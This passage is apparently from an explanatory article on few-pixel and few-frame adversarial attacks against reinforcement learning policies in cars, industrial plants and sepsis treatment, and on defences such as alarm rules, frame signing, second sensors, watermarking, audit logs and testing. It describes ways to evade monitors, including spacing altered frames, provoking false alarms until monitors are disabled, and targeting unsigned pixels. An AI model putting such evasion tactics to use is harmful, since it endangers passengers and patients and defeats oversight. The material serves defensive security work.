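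A rule that raises an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row, like the one Sun and colleagues tested, misses the shortest attacks. Even a monitor that recognises 90% of altered frames, independently, catches an attack on three consecutive frames only 73% of the time. An attacker who knows the rule can also evade it by leaving clean frames between the altered ones.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma. Acting on every signal costs too much because most are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes *waiting-time policies*. Waiting suits cases where an intruder stays on the network and keeps producing signals, but an attack on six frames may produce no further signals.

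Hospital alarms show when a delay works well. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. One 16-bed unit also monitored the *ST segment*, a part of the heart's electrical trace that can show poor blood supply to the heart. Of its 6,196 ST alarms, 91% lasted a minute or less, so a one-minute delay would have removed them. The delay would have done little harm, because the medical criterion requires the change to last at least a minute.

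The same was true of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 genuine alarms, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. The twelve that lasted 30 seconds or more were all life-threatening. A delay works for these alarms because brief events are usually harmless, but a one-frame adversarial attack at the right moment can be as harmful as a long one.

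### Time to harm in a car, a factory and a hospital

The time available to act on an alarm depends on how often the policy acts and how quickly a wrong action does harm. The table is for a monitor that checks every decision, runs all day and flags 1% of clean decisions. The decision rates for cars and industry are examples.

| Setting | Decisions | False alarms per day | Usual time from wrong action to harm |
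|---|---|---|---|
| Car or drone | 30 a second | 25,920 | fractions of a second to a few seconds |
| Industrial process | 1 a second | 864 | seconds to minutes |
| Sepsis treatment, one patient | 1 every four hours | 0.06 | hours, but less for some drugs |

A car that starts to steer sharply, accelerating sideways at 3 metres per second squared, moves a metre to the side in 0.8 seconds, which may put it in the next lane. At 30 checks a second, the monitor receives about 25 frames in that time, and the car also needs time to respond. In the tests by Mittag and colleagues, the shortest average delay of any detector was 49 steps, or 1.6 seconds at this rate. A drone flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away has half a second before it hits.

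If the attacker alters only six consecutive frames, the same steering error lasts 0.2 seconds and moves the car 6 cm, which the policy can usually correct. In a turn across oncoming traffic, the policy may not be able to correct the error, and an alarm that comes even a second afterward is too late.

So far, reinforcement learning seems to play a limited role in steering ordinary cars. Kendall and colleagues' car had a safety driver, and much of the later research uses simulators. Companies that operate driverless cars publish little about how they train their software, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of it depends on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has gone further in drones. In 2023, a drone using a policy trained with it beat human champions in races, but on a known course.

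Industrial processes often respond more slowly. If a policy fills a tank 50 litres a second faster than it drains it, and the tank has room for another 10 cubic metres, the tank overflows after 200 seconds. A monitor that checks once a second could wait for ten suspicious readings and still leave more than three minutes to respond. The attacker also has to keep the valve in the wrong position, because each second there adds only 50 litres, so a restrictive attack is poorly suited to flooding this tank.

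Other industrial actions, such as opening a circuit breaker, take effect at once. After a power grid suddenly loses a large generator, its frequency can leave the safe range within seconds, whereas an overloaded line usually takes minutes to overheat. A single delay for every alarm would be too long for some events and needlessly short for others.

A few industrial systems have used reinforcement learning on real equipment. Yokogawa reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning had controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention nuclear fusion as another application. These examples show that the technique can work outside a simulator, but not that it is common in plants or on power grids.

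### Four hours to check a dose

Qu and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit the gap between recording a medical input and acting on it. A defender can also use that gap to check the input.

Research on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually leaves a long gap between treatment decisions. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, 11 of which used four-hour steps. The policy uses measurements from one step to choose the treatment for the next, so a ten-minute check takes up only about 4% of the interval.

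That is enough time for checks that are too slow for a car. One is Tramèr's search through 1.8 million versions of an image to undo a one-pixel change, which takes three minutes at 10,000 versions a second but still needs a robust detector. A nurse could also repeat a suspicious blood pressure reading.

There are also far fewer decisions to check. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the standard set-up, which covers 72 hours and at most 18 decisions per patient. If a monitor flags 1% of clean decisions independently, about 17% of patients will have at least one false alarm. A unit with 20 such patients would have about one false alarm a day, which a doctor could easily investigate.

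However, one altered input can do more harm when it determines treatment for hours. The patient may be on the wrong dose for four hours before the policy receives another observation, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, act within minutes. The monitor cannot wait four hours for a second suspicious decision, so it has to check each input thoroughly before treatment starts.

The check also has to come after the attacker's last chance to change the input. If the monitor checks measurements in a database at noon and the policy reads them from that database at one o'clock, an attacker can alter them in between. The policy should use the exact copy that the monitor checked.

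Future systems may have less time to act on an alarm. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and the policies with one- and two-hour steps performed best overall in one of their two training set-ups. With one-hour steps, their longest patient records would contain 80 decisions, and a monitor with the same 1% false-alarm rate per decision would raise at least one false alarm for about 55% of those patients. Sun and Tang's policies read 38 values for each period, such as vital signs and laboratory results, rather than images, so the nearest equivalent of a few-pixel attack would change a few of those values.

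In medicine, reinforcement learning is still mostly being evaluated. The best-known system, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. A copy of its trial registration on Syfrah describes a first test in "shadow mode", in which off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data, and a planned second test in real time at the bedside. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for an observational study in four intensive care units, whose aims include confirming that the software is reliable.

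Reinforcement learning can also influence treatment without choosing each dose. The OVISS study, for example, linked earlier use of the drug vasopressin in sepsis to fewer deaths in hospital. Doctors could adopt that finding as an ordinary guideline, which would leave no policy at the bedside to attack. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review, says that reinforcement learning models need testing on new patients before deployment and should support clinicians' judgment instead of replacing it.

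### What should the system do after an alarm?

The simplest response is to ignore the suspicious frame. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 cm between frames, so losing one does little harm. At a 1% false-positive rate, the policy would lose 36 seconds of video an hour, mostly in short gaps if the false alarms are scattered. However, a policy that expects four frames still needs something in place of the missing one. If the system repeats the previous frame, a moving object appears to stop for an instant. An attacker who triggers an alarm on every frame can leave the policy without new images.

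Another option is to hold the last action. If a car driving straight at 50 km/h enters a bend with a radius of 50 metres, holding the steering for one frame puts it 2 mm off course, but for a full second puts it 1.9 metres off. An attacker could alter one frame to make the policy steer the wrong way, then make the next frames obviously abnormal. If the monitor missed the first change, the system would respond to the later ones by holding the wrong steering angle. In medicine, holding the last action could leave a patient on an outdated dose for another four hours.

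The system can also switch to a simple safe controller, for example one that pulls the car over and stops. This can limit the damage from an attack even if nobody knows which frame the attacker changed, provided that the controller doesn't rely on the same altered images. But stopping delays the trip, annoys passengers and can cause a rear-end collision. In a factory, stopping may ruin a batch of product.

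A safe controller also lets the attacker target the alarm, which is easier than targeting the policy. Almost any change that looks abnormal will set off an alarm, whereas making the policy choose the wrong action requires finding a pixel that matters, which took up to 400 trials per frame in the 2019 experiments. If one white pixel can stop a car, an attacker can block a road without learning anything about the policy. Requiring more evidence before stopping makes this harder, but also lets more short attacks through.

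The delay in handing over to a person matters most in a car, because a driver who was looking elsewhere may need several seconds to understand the situation. A control-room operator may have minutes to respond, and a doctor often has longer. Each false alarm also takes up attention and makes people less likely to believe the next alarm.

An engineer can match the response to the strength of the evidence. The system might skip a single suspicious frame, slow down after several within a few seconds, and stop fully or hand over control only after a sustained anomaly. A false alarm based on weak evidence then causes little disruption. But if an attack changes only a few frames, skipping has to work immediately, because there won't be enough evidence in time to trigger the stronger responses.

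### Alarm fatigue

Intensive care is an example of people receiving too many alarms. Drew and colleagues counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in 31 days, most of them silent messages on a screen. The audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the overall percentage is a poor estimate for a typical patient. Still, 32% of the alarms for *ventricular fibrillation*, in which the heart stops pumping blood, were false.

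When most alarms don't matter, staff may stop responding to them. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital patient whose monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest in 2010. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and US government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They classed an alarm as *nonactionable* if it was invalid or didn't call for treatment or a consultation. They found that 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were nonactionable. The table shows the modelled time nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room.

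| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would workload, which Bonafide and colleagues couldn't adjust for. The highest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the highest group had the shortest raw median response time, at 8.3 minutes, although its slowest responses were much slower than the lowest group's. The evidence for a delay is therefore stronger in intensive care than on the ward.

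Ignoring an alarm can also be a reasonable decision. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses in one children's unit didn't respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they judged that the patient needed nothing further. But the same habit could lead them to dismiss the rare alarm that does need a response.

Nobody has measured how people respond to alarms about attacks on trained policies. If only one alarm in 30,000 is correct, operators would have far less reason to trust the alarms than nurses have to trust bedside monitors. Axelsson, drawing on research into plant control, thinks most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. Cutting false alarms might not restore their attention either. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) write in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method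 for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* that it's still unknown whether reducing nonactionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue.

An attacker can exploit false alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should get past an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. Someone attacking a policy could deliberately cause false alarms by placing harmless white pixels in ordinary frames for several weeks. The operator might then raise the alarm threshold or switch the monitor off, and the attacker could begin the real attack.

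## What can be checked outside the input stream?

An engineer can avoid many false alarms by checking an input against something the attacker can't reach. A camera can attach a cryptographic tag to each frame, which lets a computer detect a change to even one pixel in transit. A second sensor can detect a car ahead when the policy acts as if the road were clear. The tag suits few-pixel attacks best, but it protects a frame only between the camera chip and the computer that checks the tag.

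### What access does the attacker need?

An attacker usually has to control the data path behind the sensor to change one chosen pixel in one chosen frame. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on the security of cameras in autonomous vehicles and rates the risk of each attack from 1 to 5, using the automotive security standard ISO 21434. An attack on the link between camera and processor got the lowest risk rating because it needs specially built equipment, several experts and access from within 10 cm. Attacks on later stages tend to do more harm, but the attacker often has to break into another component first.

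That rating may be too low for some link attacks, since commercially available adapters can already feed false video into a device. However, those adapters replace the whole video. To change one pixel in a live stream, the attacker's device has to read, alter and forward every frame without a noticeable delay.

An attacker with a projector or screen can choose when an image appears and for how long, whereas a sticker on a road sign stays in view for many frames. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road by showing a stop sign for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard. At 30 frames a second, that is about four frames. An attacker outside the car can therefore alter only a few frames, though a whole stop sign covers far more than a few pixels.

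### Signing frames at the sensor

A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag that a device calculates from data and a secret key. To protect a video stream, the camera sensor and the processor share a key and follow four steps.

1. The sensor calculates a tag from the frame's pixels, a frame counter and the key.
2. It sends the frame, the counter and the tag.
3. The processor calculates the tag again from what it received.
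4. It rejects the frame if the tags differ or the counter is out of sequence.

Changing one pixel from 12 to 13 produces a completely different tag. An attacker without the key would have to guess the new tag, and a guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in $3\times10^{38}$ tries. The counter stops the attacker from resending an old frame with its old tag, as *Signing Right Away* explains.

Unlike image detectors, a tag check does not mistake natural specks for attacks. The sensor tags whatever it records, so snow, glare and faulty pixels all pass. A damaged cable can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch shows that the data changed but not that someone changed it deliberately.

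The MIPI Alliance, an industry group, publishes the standard that many cars use to connect cameras to processors, and it has added a security framework with tags of this kind. According to MIPI, a sensor can send one tag for each message, each type of data or each frame. MIPI has also added protection for the commands that control a camera. The spoofing tool described earlier halts a camera by sending such a command, although it works on a different type of link. MIPI's publication of these security specifications doesn't show how many cars use them.

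The framework also lets a manufacturer protect only part of each frame, or switch protection off. MIPI's *Automotive Imaging Systems* recommends partial protection to reduce bandwidth, power and heat, with more protection for more critical data. Partial protection is risky against a restrictive attack, which needs only one pixel. If the tags cover 90% of a two-megapixel image, the attacker still has 200,000 unprotected pixels to choose from. Those pixels may have less influence on the policy, but someone would have to test that.

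### Where signing fails

A valid tag shows that the processor received what the sensor sent. It says nothing about what happened before or after.

| Where the attacker acts | Does the tag reveal the change? |
|---|---|
| A sticker, projection or billboard in the scene | No |
| Interference with the sensor before it digitises the image | No |
| Malicious software inside the sensor | No, if it alters the frame before the tag |
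| The link between sensor and processor | Yes, if the tag covers the altered pixels |
| The processor's memory, after the check | No |

The first row includes attacks that look real to everyone. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a test in which a projector casts false lane markings on the road. The camera correctly records the projected light, so the image it tags is genuine even though the lane markings are false.

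Electromagnetic interference can change the image inside the camera. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* reports coloured bands that appeared when researchers placed an antenna about 5 cm from a camera's cable. Earlier attacks produced purple stripes through lost data packets, which a tag should reveal. The coloured bands appeared without packet loss, and the researchers think the signal acted on the pixels directly, before digital integrity checks could apply. They didn't test a camera that tags its frames and left the physical mechanism to later work. The bands are also much larger than a one-pixel change. The single-pixel attack by Köhler and colleagues came closer to that scale, but only on CCD sensors.

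The last row of the table covers the 2019 attack, which added its pixels after the software had shrunk the frame. Even if the original camera image were tagged perfectly, the policy would still receive the altered copy. To prevent this, the system has to protect every step from the sensor to the policy. *Signing Right Away* proposes processing images in an isolated part of the chip that the main operating system can't read or change. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes a similar idea for still photographs from an Apple camera. The sensor signs the raw pixels, and Apple's servers check the signature before they produce the viewable image. A car would have to do this checking and processing on board, many times a second.

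Signing also depends on keeping the keys secret. *Signing Right Away* cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted private signing keys from the software of Canon and Nikon cameras. Anyone with such a key can sign a false image. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that an attacker who gets in before the signing step can also produce malicious code with a valid signature.

### Asking a second sensor

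An independent sensor can expose a false scene that has a valid tag. Suppose a radar measures a gap of 20 metres to the car ahead, closing at 10 metres per second. At that rate, the cars will collide in two seconds. If an altered pixel makes the policy accelerate, a simple program that reads only the radar can block the command. The program doesn't need to find the pixel, and it also helps if the policy makes the same mistake without an attack.

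Comparing the actions that each sensor's data support would be much easier than comparing the raw data. Even two cameras side by side record slightly different images, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would raise constant false alarms. In a factory, simple arithmetic can also provide a check on the camera. If 60 litres a second flow into a tank and 50 flow out, the camera should show the volume rising by 10 litres a second.

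An independent sensor could supply the one true observation needed to expose the false scene that SHIFT-I creates. However, Sun and colleagues note that a short attack may do its harm before the agent detects the attack.

A restrictive attack is harder to catch with a second sensor, because the policy receives true frames 99% of the time. A true frame from a moment later doesn't contradict the altered one, so the sensor has to take its reading while the policy is using the altered frame. If the sensor reports once a second and the policy acts 15 times a second, the sensor's readings coincide with at least one of six scattered altered frames only about a third of the time. Even then, the sensor helps only if it measures what the attack changed, and a radar, for example, can't detect whether a traffic light is red.

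The two sensors also have to be independent in practice. An intruder in a computer that processes data from both can alter both sets of data. Kühr and colleagues cite attacks on systems that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and they suggest that physical objects could confuse both sensors at once.

A car could also check what it perceives against maps and digital road signs. A map could show that a stretch of motorway has no stop sign, though it would be wrong about temporary signs. Kühr and colleagues consider the security benefits of digital signals from the road underexplored. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same main title, points out that cars can't ask a third party to confirm what they perceive, because the necessary communication systems aren't in place.

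### Watermarking the controls

A controller can test whether its sensor readings are real by making small secret changes to its commands, because real readings will respond to those changes. This technique is called *physical watermarking* and is unrelated to image watermarking. Rani and Franceschetti describe it as a countermeasure to *replay attacks*, in which the attacker records normal readings and later plays them back to hide what the machine is doing.

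Consider a pump whose speed $x$ follows the command $u$ like this:

$$x_{t+1}=0.8\,x_t+u_t+\text{noise}$$

A constant command of 10 keeps the speed at about 50. The controller secretly adds 0.5 or −0.5 at random to each command. At one step the reading is 50 and the controller adds 0.5, so the next reading should be about 50.5 instead of 50.

Suppose the real pump then reads 50.6. The controller subtracts 50, the expected reading without the watermark, and multiplies the difference of 0.6 by the watermark of 0.5, which gives 0.3. If an attacker instead replays yesterday's readings from a moment when the watermark was −0.5, the controller receives 49.4, and the same calculation gives −0.3.

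One step is weak evidence because noise could produce either result. Over many steps, the products average 0.25 for real feedback and zero for a replay. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the controller needs about 45 steps to detect 90% of replays with 3% false alarms. If a replay lasts only six steps and the controller happens to test exactly those six, it detects about 28% of such replays. A larger watermark would reduce the number of steps needed but disturb the pump more. This example's watermark already makes the speed about 12% more variable.

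Watermarking is a poor defence against a one-pixel attack because the rest of the altered frame is real and still shows the car responding to every secret change in the steering. Watermarking can expose an attacker who replaces the whole scene, but only if the attacker can't see the commands. The simulated readings in the perfect illusory attack on Pendulum, for example, would respond to a watermark just as real ones would.

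Some controllers can't use a watermark. A policy that chooses between left and right in Breakout can't make a small change to its action. A hospital would need a very good reason to vary a patient's drug dose at random.

### What to record for an audit

After an accident, investigators can look for tampering by repeating the policy's calculation. For each decision, the system should save:

- the raw frames, with their tags and times
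- the small, processed input that the policy received
- the probability of each action
- the action that the system carried out
- the versions of the policy and the processing software

The investigators start with the raw frames, repeat the shrinking and stacking, and compare the result with the saved input. If a pixel has a brightness of 240 in the saved input and 12 in the recalculated one, something changed it before it reached the policy. To check whether the change affected the policy's action, they run the policy on both versions. If it steers right on the recalculated input and left on the saved one, the change explains the wrong turn.

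| What doesn't match | Where the change probably happened |
|---|---|
| Raw frame and its tag | Between the sensor and the recorder |
| Recalculated input and saved input | During or after processing |
| Recalculated probabilities and saved probabilities | In the policy, or in the input after the system saved it |
| Saved probabilities and the action carried out | After the policy |

The first two comparisons should show an exact match if the software always processes an image the same way. The probabilities may differ slightly between computers because of rounding. If the policy picks actions at random according to their probabilities, investigators also need the random number it used.

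Replaying the frames won't reveal the attack if the attacker altered them before the system recorded them and they have no tags, because the altered frames will reproduce the saved input. An attacker who can rewrite the policy's memory may also be able to rewrite a log on the same computer, so the system should send the log to a separate device that can add records but not change existing ones.

Raw frames still help with attacks that enter through the camera lens. WIRED's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* reports that, according to the researchers, brief images on a billboard leave no physical evidence. The car's own recording may therefore be the only remaining record of a false stop sign shown this way.

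### Sampling misses most short attacks

Saving every input can take a lot of space. Small 84 × 84 inputs are manageable, at about 9 gigabytes a day for 15 inputs a second. But uncompressed 1,920 × 1,080 video with 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second takes about 336 gigabytes an hour. Ordinary video compression would shrink this greatly, but it could also smooth away an altered pixel.

An operator might therefore save a random 1% of frames. If an attacker altered six frames, the chance of saving at least one of them is

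$$1-0.99^6\approx 5.9\%$$

Random sampling must save about 32% of frames to have a 90% chance of including at least one altered frame from a six-frame attack. It works better against repeated attacks. After ten six-frame attacks, a 1% sample has about a 45% chance of containing an altered frame.

Investigators also need more than the sampled frame to repeat a decision, because an Atari policy receives four frames at once. Saving all four for each sampled decision can also raise the chance of capturing an altered frame. A frame altered before stacking is used in four decisions, so a 1% sample of decisions would include at least one of six scattered altered frames about 21% of the time. If the attacker instead alters the stack directly, so that each alteration affects only one decision, the chance remains 5.9%.

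It would be better to save the frames most likely to matter. The system can keep the last five minutes of raw video, about 28 gigabytes for this camera, and preserve it after a crash, an alarm or a driver's intervention. It can also save a *hash* of every frame, a fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, that changes if any pixel changes. A hash can show that a frame isn't the original, but not which pixel the attacker changed.

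A second computer could repeat the processing of each raw frame while the car is driving and immediately compare the result with the policy's input. This would catch a change made after the raw frame reached both computers, with almost no false alarms. It would need more hardware, but much less than running a second policy.

### Looking for the attacker's practice runs

A defender could also use a log of calls to the policy to detect an attacker who searches for a harmful pixel by trial and error. During a search like the one in 2019, a policy that normally makes 15 decisions a second might receive up to 400 nearly identical inputs for one frame. If each trial changes one pixel of the same frame, any two trials differ by at most two pixels.

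Defenders can check a log of calls to the policy for both the number of calls and their similarity. Similarity alone isn't enough, because consecutive frames of a still scene are also nearly identical. In a car, the simplest rule is that only the camera software may call the policy, once per decision, so any extra call is suspicious. A hospital system that many doctors use over a network needs a looser rule, and an attacker could spread trial calls over several accounts and weeks.

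The lack of such traces is only weak evidence that nobody is preparing an attack, because an attacker can buy the same model of car and probe it in a garage, steal a copy of the network, or work from recordings alone.

### Tests before release

A manufacturer can search for harmful pixels before an attacker does. The test should cover several attack budgets, since a system that resists one altered pixel may fail with five. For example, the tester could try 16 combinations, altering 1, 2, 5 or 10 pixels in 1, 6, 27 or all frames. For each combination, the tester should choose the most damaging moments and use both an ordinary attacker and an adaptive one. The adaptive attacker would look for pixels that the tags don't cover, or move a small object by one position instead of adding a white dot.

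The results need more than one detection rate. An alarm might go off in 95% of attacks, but before the crash in only 40%. The tester should therefore report the following for each budget:

- how much harm the attack did
- how often the alarm went off at all
- how often it went off early enough to prevent harm
- how many false alarms occurred per hour of clean driving, on different roads and in bad weather

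If a monitor catches all of 59 independent attacks, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attacks of that type. Testing two attackers at 16 budgets each to this standard takes 1,888 attacked episodes. An unattacked Breakout game lasts about 36 seconds, so episodes of that length would take about 19 hours in total, not counting the search for good perturbations. Time is therefore not a good reason to skip these tests in a simulator, though tests on real cars are much slower and more dangerous.

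Simulators can also miss weaknesses in the hardware. Kühr and colleagues found no existing test equipment that covered the whole path from the scene to the software, so they built their own and published the design. With equipment like this, a tester can check whether a one-pixel change in front of the lens survives the camera's processing. The tester should also attack the processed input directly, because an attacker has the most control there.

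### What the rules ask for

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act bear directly on these attacks. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace situations that may create a risk. It doesn't specifically require raw frames or action probabilities. Another article requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 15 requires a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail. It doesn't set a required detection rate or a limit on detection delay.

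These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few weeks earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both articles. The new dates depend on the type of system.

| Example | When Articles 12 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
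| A policy that serves as a safety component of an electricity or water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| A policy in a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| A policy in factory machinery | Not directly; separate rules for machinery |
| A policy that drives a car | Not directly; vehicle approval rules |

The original Act already put cars under separate rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the 2026 regulation moved machinery to the same list. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that software that only assists users or improves performance won't automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. A policy that only saves energy in a plant might therefore be exempt from these duties. White & Case also note that many of the technical standards are still in development,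 so manufacturers don't yet know exactly what Article 15 will require.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A restrictive attack would count as an *evasion attack*, which changes the input to a trained model. The taxonomy also sorts attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities, including the ability to query the model. It gives testers a common vocabulary, but it is voluntary and doesn't set a pass mark.

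Vehicle rules come closer to requiring the records that investigators need. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU and many other countries apply, requires manufacturers to detect and prevent cyberattacks on their vehicles and to provide data for analysing them afterwards. Another UN rule, for automated lane keeping, requires cars to record events such as the driver switching the system on or the system asking the driver to take over. It doesn't require them to record camera images, so a car could comply without keeping the images investigators would need to find an altered pixel.

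For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends authentication, integrity checks, security logs and penetration tests. Its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI also lists evasion as a threat manufacturers should consider. None of these rules or guidelines sets a specific test for attacks on a few pixels or frames.

### Has anyone done this in the real world?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker changing a few pixels or frames to mislead a reinforcement learning policy in everyday use. The Tesla test comes closest in timing, at about four frames, and it involved a car on general sale. But researchers ran the test, they showed a whole stop sign, and the attack doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

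Nassi, Nassi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that attacks exploiting a car's inability to check its perception with others had not yet occurred in the wild. They suggested that the risk of being identified deterred attackers. Their statement is now six years old, and attacking remotely through a hacked billboard would reduce that risk.

Rani and Franceschetti list well-known attacks on industrial systems, including those on the Ukrainian power grid, a German steel mill and Iran's uranium enrichment plant. These attacks targeted conventional computers and controllers. Stuxnet, the attack on the Iranian plant, is the most similar to an adversarial attack on a reinforcement learning agent, because the malware played back normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges. But it replaced whole sets of readings over long periods, and the plant had no trained policy to mislead.

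The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none have happened. Most systems don't keep the exact inputs that would prove an attack, and investigators may blame an ordinary fault. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers behind the Tesla test, told WIRED, "Somebody's car will just react, and they won't understand why." If investigators recognised only 1% of such attacks, there would be about a 90% chance that they missed all of the first ten. A simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that few reinforcement learning policies control anything dangerous outside a laboratory, and an attacker who has broken into a car or a factory usually has easier ways to do harm.
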